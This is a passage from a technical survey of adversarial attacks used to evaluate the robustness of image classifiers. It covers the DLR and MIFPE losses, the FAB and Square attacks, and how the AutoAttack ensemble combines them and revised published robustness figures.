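| AutoAttack | 34.19% | 36.65% | 36.46% |
| Ensemble with Margin Decomposition | 33.84% | 36.25% | 36.55% |

This is a serious criticism of untargeted DLR, which overestimated robustness by 8 to 11 points compared with Margin Decomposition. It matters much less for AutoAttack, which uses the targeted version. On the 17 networks in the study, replacing two of AutoAttack's components with Margin Decomposition attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.40 points.

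The targeted attacks in the table had ten times as many steps, so part of their advantage, though probably not most of it, comes from extra computation. Croce and Hein compared five restarts of untargeted DLR with one run against each of nine target classes. The targeted runs took less than twice the computation but reduced robust accuracy on the sensible adversarial learning network from 48.41% to 35.93%.

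Imbalanced gradients may also explain why DLR beat Carlini-Wagner so clearly on the bilateral networks. In the imbalanced networks, the gradient term that lowers the correct logit dominates, and DLR's gradient gives that term less weight. This is an inference from the formula for DLR's gradient, and the third logit complicates it.

### Floating-point error and replacement losses

Yu and Xu argue that floating-point error weakens cross-entropy attacks even when the gradient has not rounded to zero. They rescaled the logits at every iteration to hold the gap between the top two at a fixed value, and found that PGD was strongest when that value was around 1. Their proposed loss, MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is cross-entropy with this rescaling:

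$$\mathrm{MIFPE} = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{z}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}},\, y\right),$$

where the attack treats the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. They also found that attacks became stronger when more logits contributed to the gradient, and fault Carlini-Wagner and DLR for discarding most of them.

Rescaling clearly helps, but rounding error probably doesn't explain all of the benefit. When Yu and Xu repeated the experiment in half, single and double precision, the results followed a similar pattern, except for the point at which the gradient vanished. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in double precision than in single precision, so if they were the main problem, double precision should have largely removed it.

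Rescaling also changes the exact gradient, so it would help an attack even without rounding errors. With logits (6, 4, 1, 0), the runner-up receives about 94% of the weight the gradient places on the wrong classes. Dividing the logits by 2, so that the top two differ by 1, lowers the runner-up's share to about 74% and raises the combined share of the other two classes to about 26%.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed gap of 1 with a value recalculated at each iteration. They ran this loss, T-MIFPE, with 100 iterations of PGD, using momentum and a shrinking step size. The table gives robust accuracy on four of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested. The AutoAttack figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models.

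| Network | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

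In the first row, the same cross-entropy loss gives 79% with the original logits and 40% with rescaled ones, which confirms the rescaling experiment. T-MIFPE was stronger than cross-entropy and DLR on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested under l-infinity, but it improved on the simpler MIFPE by less than 0.2 points.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes measuring the margin between probabilities instead of logits and reports that the resulting attack consistently beats other individual attacks on RobustBench's top-ranked models.

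A single attack that takes little compute can come close to AutoAttack if it uses a better loss. T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of the 15 networks, although AutoAttack uses at least 4,900 iterations. But on the network with max-margin training, T-MIFPE overestimated robustness by more than 7 points.

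## FAB and Square Attack, the components that work differently

APGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed radius, so it depends on a suitable loss and useful gradients. AutoAttack's other two attacks avoid some of this dependence. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) uses gradients to estimate where the model's decision changes and looks for the nearest such point, without needing a loss or a step size. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake.

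### Estimating the distance to the boundary

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, which tries to find the smallest change that makes a model misclassify an image. PGD tests one radius at a time, so measuring robust accuracy at five radii takes five runs. FAB gives the size of the smallest change it found for each image, and comparing those sizes with any ε gives the robust accuracy at that ε. AutoAttack needs only one radius, ε, and counts FAB as successful on an image if the adversarial example FAB finds is within ε of the original.

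The decision boundary between the correct class y and a wrong class l is the set of images on which their logits are equal. In a neural network this surface is curved, and finding its nearest point exactly is impractical for large networks. FAB therefore replaces the two logits with their linear approximations at the current point $x^{(i)}$, which turns the boundary into a flat hyperplane. The distance to the hyperplane has a simple formula:

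$$d_p\big(x^{(i)}, l\big) = \frac{\big|z_l(x^{(i)}) - z_y(x^{(i)})\big|}{\big\|\nabla z_l(x^{(i)}) - \nabla z_y(x^{(i)})\big\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The numerator is the gap between the logits, and the denominator measures how fast the attacker can close it. The denominator uses the dual of the threat model's norm. For l2 this is the l2 norm, and for l-infinity it is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If every pixel value moves by t in the direction that helps the attacker, the gap shrinks by t times that sum.

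Suppose the gap is 2 and the sum is 80. The l-infinity distance is then 2/80 = 0.025, which is inside the usual radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. If the sum were 50, the distance would be 0.04, which is outside that radius.

FAB computes this distance for every wrong class and moves towards the nearest hyperplane, which may not be the runner-up's. If the runner-up has the gap of 2 and the sum of 80, its hyperplane is 0.025 away, and a third class with a gap of 3 and a sum of 150 is closer, at 0.02.

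The formula ignores the limits on pixel values, such as the fact that a black pixel cannot get darker. If half of the sum of 80 came from pixels already at the end of their range, the other pixels would have to close the gap alone, and the distance would double to 0.05. FAB finds the nearest point on the hyperplane that is also a valid image, which takes about as much computation as sorting the pixel values. If the hyperplane contains no valid image, FAB moves to the valid image closest to the hyperplane.

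DeepFool, an earlier attack based on the same linear approximation, ignores the limits and clips the result afterwards. In this example, it would move every pixel by 0.025, but clipping would undo half of the change and leave the image halfway to the boundary.

### Staying close to the original image

Repeated projection finds a boundary quickly, but it can drift. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point, and nothing keeps that point near the original image. FAB therefore also projects the original image onto the same hyperplane, and mixes the two results:

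$$x^{(i+1)} = \operatorname{clip}\Big((1-\alpha)\big(x^{(i)} + \eta\,\delta^{(i)}\big) + \alpha\big(x_{\text{orig}} + \eta\,\delta_{\text{orig}}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\delta^{(i)}$ is the shortest valid move from the current point to the hyperplane, and $\delta_{\text{orig}}$ is the shortest valid move from the original image. The factor η lengthens both moves slightly so that the new point crosses the boundary instead of landing on it. The weight of the original image's projection is

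$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{\|\delta^{(i)}\|_p}{\|\delta^{(i)}\|_p + \|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|_p},\ \alpha_{\max}\right\}.$$

When the current point is close to the boundary, α is small and FAB stays near that point. FAB caps α because it computes the hyperplane at the current point, and that hyperplane may approximate the boundary poorly near the original image. Croce and Hein set the cap to 0.1 and η to 1.05 for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

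When the new point is misclassified, FAB saves it if it is the closest adversarial example so far. Either way, FAB then moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. This step usually leaves the point near the decision boundary but closer to the original, so the adversarial examples found later tend to need smaller changes to the image.

In the example with a distance of 0.025, the first step starts at the original image, so both projections are the same. With η = 1.05, the step has length 0.02625. If the model misclassifies the resulting point, FAB records its distance, 0.02625, steps back to a distance of about 0.0236 and computes new gradients. If the new hyperplane is 0.002 from the current point and 0.022 from the original image, α is 0.002/0.024, or about 0.08. If the current point were 0.01 from the hyperplane instead, the formula would give 0.31 and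 the cap would reduce it to 0.1.

The original algorithm ends with a search that takes three extra evaluations of the model, along the line between the best adversarial example and the original image. AutoAttack's code leaves this search out.

### What FAB gains, and what it costs

Like the DLR loss, the distance FAB computes does not change when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number, so very large logits do not stop FAB the way they stop PGD with cross-entropy.

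Croce and Hein tested this at a radius of 8/255 on Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which was not adversarially trained. PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 90.2% with either of two step sizes. After they divided the logits by a million, robust accuracy fell to 12.9% with a step of ε/10 and 2.5% with a step of ε/2. FAB reduced it to 0.3% on the original network, without rescaling or a step size to choose.

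On ordinary networks the advantage is smaller. Croce and Hein compared FAB and PGD, each with 100 restarts, on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five radii each. Under l-infinity, average robust accuracy was 45.47% for FAB and 46.07% for PGD, and in one case FAB was 17.1 points worse than the best attack. Under l2, the averages were 35.57% for FAB and 44.94% for PGD. Part of that gap comes from an MNIST network on which PGD fails because of gradient masking. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly better under both norms.

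Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each for PGD. In the CIFAR-10 experiments on 1,000 images, FAB took about 12,100 seconds. PGD took about 31,900 seconds for five separate radii, or roughly 6,400 per radius. AutoAttack therefore uses more computation per iteration for FAB than for PGD, without using FAB's ability to measure robustness at many radii at once.

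### Why AutoAttack uses the targeted form

FAB needs the gradient of every logit at every iteration to find the nearest hyperplane. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is ten gradients of 3,072 numbers each. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, it is 1,000 gradients, one per class, with about 150 million numbers in total, or roughly 600 megabytes in single precision.

Targeted FAB fixes one wrong class for the whole run and computes only the gradient of the difference between that class's logit and the correct class's, so the computation per run no longer grows with the number of classes. AutoAttack runs it for 100 iterations against each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. The target only guides the search, and any misclassification counts as a success.

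Croce and Hein compared nine runs of targeted FAB with five restarts of untargeted FAB. On 32 CIFAR-10 models, the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy on 29, the same on two and higher on one. On MNIST, it was the weaker attack on eight of nine models.

| Model | Untargeted FAB | Targeted FAB |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 45.41% | 44.75% |
| Max-margin adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.18% | 42.47% |
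| Sensible adversarial learning, CIFAR-10 | 38.88% | 35.41% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second network, CIFAR-10 | 31.82% | 29.10% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 91.75% | 93.69% |

Targeted FAB's gains on CIFAR-10 are more likely to come from how it chooses classes than from extra computation, because the untargeted form needs ten gradients per iteration there. Untargeted FAB uses a linear estimate to choose the class. If the estimate picks the wrong class each time, restarts may not help, while nine targeted runs try nine classes. Croce and Hein accepted targeted FAB's weaker results on MNIST because Square Attack beat both forms there.

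### Square Attack: search without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a black-box attack that uses only the model's score for each class. Many earlier black-box attacks used these scores to estimate the gradient, by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores changed. Those attacks are also vulnerable to gradient masking, because even an accurate estimate doesn't help if the gradient itself is useless. Square Attack instead uses random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s that tries a random change and keeps it only if the result is better.

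The quantity it tries to reduce, L, is the Carlini-Wagner loss with its sign reversed.

Under l-infinity, the attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it shifts each colour channel up or down by ε at random. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take the current side length h from a fixed schedule and choose a random position for an h by h square.
2. For each colour channel, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
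3. Clip each pixel value to its allowed range, as in PGD.
4. Evaluate the model, and keep the new image only if L is lower than the best value so far.

The change is 2ε because pixels are normally already at one end of their allowed range. With a radius of 8, a pixel that started at 100 is at either 92 or 108. Adding 16 moves a pixel at 92 to 108. A pixel at 108 moves to 124, and clipping returns it to 108. After every step the pixel is still at one end of its range, where successful l-infinity attacks usually put it.

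In the l2 setting, a single budget limits the total change to the image, so changing one square more means changing another less. The l2 version of Square Attack picks two windows, removes the existing change from one, and uses the freed budget in the other. There it adds a pattern with two strong centres of opposite sign, which fade towards the edges.

In AutoAttack, Square Attack runs once on each image, with a limit of 5,000 queries. Each query is one forward pass, and the attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

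### How large the squares are

A parameter p gives the share of the image that a square should cover, so on an image of w by w pixels the side length is

$$h = \operatorname{round}\big(\sqrt{p\,w^2}\big).$$

AutoAttack starts Square Attack with p = 0.8. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 by 32 pixels, the first squares have a side of √(0.8 × 1,024) ≈ 28.6, rounded to 29. Such a square covers 841 of the 1,024 pixels and fits in only 16 positions, so the early steps mostly shift the colour of the whole picture.

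The attack halves p at fixed iterations, regardless of its progress. After iteration 4,000, p is 0.00625 and the square's side is √6.4 ≈ 2.5, rounded to 3. The square then covers nine pixels and has 900 possible positions.

| Iterations | p | Side of the square on a 32 by 32 image |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.8 | 29 |
| 11–50 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 51–200 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 201–500 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.05 | 7 |
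| 1,001–2,000 | 0.025 | 5 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.0125 | 4 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 0.00625 | 3 |

This is the schedule in the Torchattacks code, which includes a halving after iteration 500 that the published description lacks. It was designed for 10,000 queries, and Croce and Hein did not compress it for AutoAttack's 5,000. Torchattacks does compress it by default, so its squares shrink to single pixels within 5,000 queries. Two evaluations that both report "Square Attack with 5,000 queries" may have used different attacks.

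Andriushchenko and colleagues tested starting values of p from 0.0125 to 0.4 on an undefended ImageNet network. The attack succeeded on every image, averaging fewer than 140 queries at each setting. AutoAttack starts p at 0.8, above that range, but keeps it there for only about the first ten iterations. Because the network was undefended, the test provides little evidence about how much the starting value matters on a robust one.

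### Why squares

The first layer of most image classifiers slides small filters across the picture. A filter responds most strongly when the attacker controls every pixel under it. If the attacker can change 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square completely covers a 3 by 3 filter in 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle in 14, and a 2 by 18 strip in none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square covers the most filter positions.

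Using the same sign throughout a colour channel also helps, because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. If 100 pixels all have a gradient of 1, shifting them together by one unit changes the loss by 100. With independent random signs, most of the effect cancels out, and the average size of the change is about 8.

Experiments on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, support both arguments. The attack always succeeded within 10,000 queries, so the comparison is about speed.

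| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 |
| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Stripes | 339 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 |
| Square | One per channel | Random noise | 91 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 |

Moving from scattered pixels to squares makes the largest difference. The stripes save fewer queries on average, but on VGG-16, another undefended network, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

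The theory offers less assurance about robust models. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a related random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but their proof assumes a smooth loss, no limit on the size of the change and an independent sign for every pixel, so it doesn't cover the version of Square Attack in AutoAttack. A point with zero gradient also need not be an adversarial example.

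### Masked gradients and the MNIST models

Square Attack is most useful when a gradient attack would need many restarts. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on three MNIST models on which PGD is known to give misleading results. One is the network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained against l-infinity attacks but attacked here under l2. The other two were trained with clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of different images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

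| Model and radius | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, l2, 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% (100 restarts) | 2.4% |
| Clean logit pairing, l-infinity, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% (10,000 restarts) | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, l-infinity, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% (10,000 restarts) | 2.6% |

These runs used 10,000 or 20,000 queries, more than the 5,000 that AutoAttack allows. Even with 5,000, Square Attack was the strongest component on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein evaluated, although it tied with targeted APGD at 0% robust accuracy on one of them. On the other eight, it reduced robust accuracy to between 0.6 and 5.6 points below the level reached by the next best attack.

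Using many more queries lowers robust accuracy only slightly on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues under l-infinity. AutoAttack's single run left robust accuracy at 88.56%. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, up to a million queries per image, and reached 88.25%. The best white-box result at the time was 88.13%.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four. Each query tests one random change, while an informative gradient gives a direction for all 3,072 pixel values at once. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack left robust accuracy at 53.10%, about nine points above targeted APGD. It did worst on a network tested at a radius of 0.02, where it left robust accuracy at 88.55% and targeted APGD left it at 0.01%.

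### A model that defeats FAB but not Square Attack

The table compares the components of AutoAttack on five models, using figures from Croce and Hein.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second network | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% |
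| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% |

FAB does well on the bilateral network, where cross-entropy misleads APGD but the gradients of the logits are still informative. FAB and Square Attack would be a poor test by themselves, because on the network of Chan and colleagues both miss adversarial examples that APGD finds easily.

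The model of Xiao and colleagues (2020) replaces the usual activation function with k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are among the largest and so make the output jump. The gradient describes the slope between jumps but gives no information about the jumps themselves.

FAB found no adversarial examples within the radius of 0.031, in either its targeted or its untargeted form, so the model's accuracy stayed at 79.28%, its accuracy on unaltered test images. This is probably because FAB's distance formula assumes that the slope at the current point continues all the way to the boundary. If the slope is misleadingly steep, FAB takes steps that are too short, and if it is misleadingly flat, FAB jumps too far and any adversarial example it finds may lie outside the radius. APGD uses only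 the direction of the gradient and starts with steps of 2ε regardless of the slope, which may be why it still found many adversarial examples.

Square Attack does not need gradients because it compares the model's scores before and after each change to the input. A sudden jump in the output can therefore help it as much as a gradual improvement. It reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, whereas Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4%.

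All four attacks together, at AutoAttack's fixed settings, left robust accuracy at 18.50% on the full test set. With ten restarts of 10,000 queries each, Square Attack reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so even the 18.50% figure was an overestimate.

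## How the four attacks are combined, and what they found

AutoAttack's standard version runs its four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The code first runs the model on the unaltered test images. Any that the model misclassifies count as not robust and are not attacked. The rest go through APGD with the cross-entropy loss, targeted APGD with the DLR loss, targeted FAB and finally Square Attack. After each attack, the code runs the model on the altered images and drops those the model misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share of the whole test set that remains at the end.

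### Budgets

The table gives the settings for the l-infinity and l2 norms. The last column gives the approximate number of forward and backward passes for an image on which the attack fails.

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations | 2,700 |
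| Square Attack | 1 | up to 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

An image that survives all four attacks takes about 9,700 passes, while one that the first attack breaks takes about 200. Evaluating a robust model therefore takes much longer than evaluating a weak one. The order of the attacks affects the number of passes but, apart from random variation, not the result. If Square Attack ran first, it would use thousands of queries on images that APGD can break in 200 passes.

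On CIFAR-10 the nine target classes include every wrong class, but on ImageNet they are only 9 out of 999.

The ensemble originally used untargeted versions of APGD-DLR and FAB, according to the code's documentation, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Croce and Hein switched to targeted versions in August 2020 because these were faster, more accurate and able to handle datasets with many classes. AutoAttack figures from the first half of 2020 may therefore come from a different set of attacks.

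The "plus" version keeps the standard attacks but gives cross-entropy APGD five restarts instead of one run. It also brings back untargeted APGD-DLR and untargeted FAB, with five restarts each. This raises the maximum number of gradient-based iterations per image from 1,900 to 3,300, while Square Attack's query budget stays at 5,000.

The additional attacks probably find few further adversarial examples on most models. When Croce and Hein compared five restarts of untargeted APGD-DLR with nine targeted runs, the targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. Untargeted APGD did better on six of nine MNIST models, but Square Attack was stronger than both versions on those six.

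### Why the combined figure is lower

For each image i and attack a, let $r_{a,i}$ be 1 if the model still classifies the image correctly after the attack, and 0 if it does not. AutoAttack's robust accuracy on n images is

$$\hat R = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a r_{a,i}.$$

This is worst-case scoring, in which an image counts as not robust if any one attack succeeds. The result can't be higher than the robust accuracy under the strongest single attack, and it is lower whenever another attack succeeds on an image where the strongest one fails.

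Here is an invented example with ten images. A cross marks an image that the model misclassifies after the attack. The model gets image 10 wrong even without an attack.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy, attack alone | Robust accuracy after this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | | | × | × | | | × | | | × | 60% | 60% |
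| APGD, targeted DLR | | | × | × | × | × | | | × | × | 40% | 30% |
| Targeted FAB | | | × | × | × | | | | × | × | 50% | 30% |
| Square Attack | | | × | | | | | × | | × | 70% | 20% |

The strongest single attack leaves 40% of the images unbroken, but all four together leave only 20%, because only cross-entropy APGD breaks image 7 and only Square Attack breaks image 8.

The second-to-last column shows how each attack does alone, and the last column shows the results when the attacks run in sequence. FAB does well alone but adds nothing in the sequence, because APGD has already broken the same images. Square Attack is the weakest of the four alone, yet it lowers the final figure by ten points. The progress log of an ordinary run contains only the figures in the last column. The code has a separate mode that produces the other column by running every attack on the full test set.

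On real models, combining attacks usually gains little. For 32 of the 49 deterministic models in Croce and Hein's results, robust accuracy under AutoAttack is less than 0.1 percentage points lower than under the best single attack. The largest gain is 2.17 points, on the second bilateral network, where FAB alone leaves 29.10% of images correctly classified and all four attacks together leave 26.93%. The next largest is 1.94 points, on the k-winners-take-all model of Xiao and colleagues. Both models probably have masked gradients, and different attacks tend to fail on different images.

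The main benefit of using four attacks is that an evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which one will work.

### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein took the 49 models from recent papers on defences. Of these, 43 were trained for l-infinity robustness and six for l2 robustness, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

Croce and Hein got most of the trained networks from the papers' authors and used the authors' code to retrain the few that were unavailable. They ran the attacks on the full test sets, except for ImageNet, where they used 1,000 validation images.

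AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models, which came from ten papers, and more than 30 points for eight of those. The largest difference was for an MNIST model, whose robust accuracy fell from the published 64.25% to zero. Among the other 35 models with lower robust accuracy, the median difference was about 3 points.

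The exception was a CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues. Their paper had reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%, a difference of three images in 10,000. They had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 iterations per image.

A difference of a few tenths of a point may not come from the attack, because a few papers had computed their figures on only part of the test set, and a retrained network may differ slightly from the original. These factors can't explain differences of 20 or 30 points.

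The large corrections also changed which defences looked best. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at a radius of 8/255, adversarial interpolation had the highest published figure (68.7%) and the second bilateral network the next highest (66.9%). Under AutoAttack they scored 36.45% and 26.93%, which put them in 17th and 22nd place. Both scored below the 44.04% of the network by Mądry and colleagues, which the newer methods were supposed to improve on.

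Published robust accuracies later moved closer to AutoAttack's. The list that Croce and Hein kept with their code includes several networks from 2020 whose published figures are within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's, probably because the authors had used AutoAttack or a similarly strong attack. But large gaps still occurred. A network by Jin and Rinard from the same year had a reported robust accuracy of 71.22%, which AutoAttack reduced to 1.35%.

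### A broken defence and a small correction

The sequence of attacks can go differently on different networks, as two CIFAR-10 examples show. The first network was trained without adversarial training, using a loss that Pang and colleagues (2020) proposed to replace the usual cross-entropy. The second, from Carmon and colleagues (2019), combined adversarial training with additional unlabelled images.

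| | Pang and colleagues | Carmon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 93.52% | 89.69% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 61.74% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 59.54% |
| Targeted FAB | 0.00% | 60.12% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 66.63% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 59.53% |
| Published figure | 31.4% | 62.5% |

Pang and colleagues' network classifies 9,352 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Cross-entropy APGD breaks 404 of them. Targeted APGD then breaks the remaining 8,948, so the evaluation ends without running FAB or Square Attack.

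The individual results also show a warning sign that Carlini and colleagues had described, in which an attack that uses no gradients outperforms one that does. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers the model's accuracy to 35.82%, while a gradient attack with cross-entropy loss lowers it only to 89.48%. The model's gradients are still useful with a suitable loss, since targeted APGD and FAB both lower accuracy to zero.

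On Carmon and colleagues' network, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within 2.2 points of one another, and Square Attack is the weakest, as expected when gradients are informative. Cross-entropy APGD accounts for about 0.8 points of the 3-point correction, and targeted APGD accounts for nearly all of the rest.

Targeted APGD alone leaves 5,954 images correctly classified, and the full ensemble leaves 5,953. FAB and Square Attack therefore remove at most one image after the two APGD attacks, although they need about 7,700 passes for each of the 5,953 remaining images, or roughly 46 million in total. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at this radius, the network ranked third by published figures but first under AutoAttack, 15 points above the network of Mądry and colleagues.

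### How badly each attack can fail

Croce and Hein measured an attack's worst failure as the largest gap between its result and that of the best single attack on the same model. The table also gives the number of models on which each attack, used alone, produced a lower figure than the original paper reported.

| Attack | Models with a figure below the published one | Worst failure, in points | Model | This attack | Best attack |
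|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 | Pang and colleagues (2020) | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 | Xiao and colleagues | 32.34% | 20.44% |
| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 | Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 20.44% |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 | Chan and colleagues | 71.43% | 0.53% |

The 70-point gap for Square Attack applies only to the main results. In Croce and Hein's additional results, which use less common radii, the gap reaches more than 88 points on a network tested at a radius of 0.02.

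Targeted APGD is clearly the most reliable of the four attacks and the best choice for someone who can run only one. Used alone, however, it would have overestimated the robustness of the k-winners-take-all model by almost 14 points compared with the full ensemble. Square Attack's 17 successes include all nine MNIST models, so its low total partly reflects the large number of CIFAR-10 networks in the sample.

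### Removing attacks one at a time

*Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each stage contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and four models. Three were ordinary robust models: a large convolutional network (WideResNet-28-10), a smaller one (PreActResNet-18) and a vision transformer (XCiT-L12). The fourth was a ResNet-18 with the k-winners-take-all defence.

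The evaluation started with cross-entropy APGD alone, then added targeted APGD, FAB and Square Attack one at a time. The table gives the l-infinity results at a radius of 8/255, with the average number of forward and backward passes per image in brackets.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | + targeted APGD | + targeted FAB | + Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% (196) | 32.2% (1,440) | 32.2% (3,290) | 32.2% (6,683) |
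| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% (186) | 41.4% (1,260) | 41.4% (2,859) | 41.4% (5,792) |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.3% (195) | 41.8% (1,262) | 41.9% (2,848) | 41.9% (5,755) |
| k-winners-take-all | 64.3% (142) | 75.6% (629) | 75.6% (1,267) | 86.5% (1,818) |

These are success rates, so a higher number means a stronger attack. They apparently include images that the model misclassified from the start. If so, a 32.2% success rate means 67.8% robust accuracy, close to the 67.31% that Al-Najjar and Jelasity obtained with the two APGD attacks on what appears to be the same WideResNet.

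On the three ordinary models, the two APGD attacks accounted for almost the whole effect. In all the settings tested under l-infinity, FAB and Square Attack succeeded on at most two images in 1,000 that the APGD attacks had missed, and under l2 they added none. They increased the running time on the WideResNet from 556 to 2,449 seconds.

The pass counts match the budgets. Square Attack added an average of 3,393 passes per image across the whole sample on the WideResNet. The expected average is 3,390 if 67.8% of the images reach Square Attack and survive all 5,000 queries.

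On the WideResNet, 678 of the 1,000 sampled images survived the two APGD attacks, and FAB and Square Attack broke none of them. With a sample this size, FAB and Square Attack could still break up to about 0.4% of such survivors (at 95% confidence), which would lower robust accuracy by 0.3 points.

On the k-winners-take-all model, by contrast, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy from 24.4% to 13.5%. FAB again added nothing, as in Croce and Hein's test of the same defence. Melis and colleagues added the attacks only in AutoAttack's order, so they did not test the two APGD attacks and Square Attack without FAB. That combination would probably have done as well as all four on this model.

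### What the EOT switch changed

Melis and colleagues also switched random starting points and expectation over transformation (EOT) on and off, and concluded that neither made much difference. The evidence supports this conclusion for random starting points on the ordinary models, where the success rate changed by at most 0.3 points. The EOT result needs a different interpretation.

EOT means averaging the gradient over many draws of a model's internal randomness. AutoAttack's rand version uses 20 draws, which would increase a 100-iteration APGD run from about 200 passes to about 4,000. In this experiment, turning on EOT raised the average for cross-entropy APGD on the WideResNet from 196 to 197, and the average for both APGD attacks from 1,440 to 1,447.

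Melis and colleagues' description of the switch suggests why. With EOT off, they set the gradient to zero before the first iteration. In APGD's code, the loop that averages gradients over draws also computes the gradient at the starting point, and by default it uses only one draw. Comments in Torchattacks' version of the loop list one forward and one backward pass. The switch therefore seems to have turned only the starting gradient of each run on or off, without ever averaging over several draws.

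The arithmetic supports this reading. The cross-entropy run adds one pass per image, and each of the nine targeted runs adds one for the roughly 68% of images that survive. That gives 1 + 9 × 0.68 ≈ 7 extra passes per image, which matches the observed increase. When the starting gradient is zero, APGD's first step doesn't move the image, so the "off" setting wastes one of the 100 iterations.

Unsurprisingly, this made little difference. Even real averaging would not have helped, because these models are deterministic and every draw would have given the same gradient. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the value of EOT against random models.

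### Whether to use a shorter ensemble

Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and running the full ensemble only when an evaluator suspects gradient masking. On the WideResNet, this would cut the running time by 77% without changing the result.

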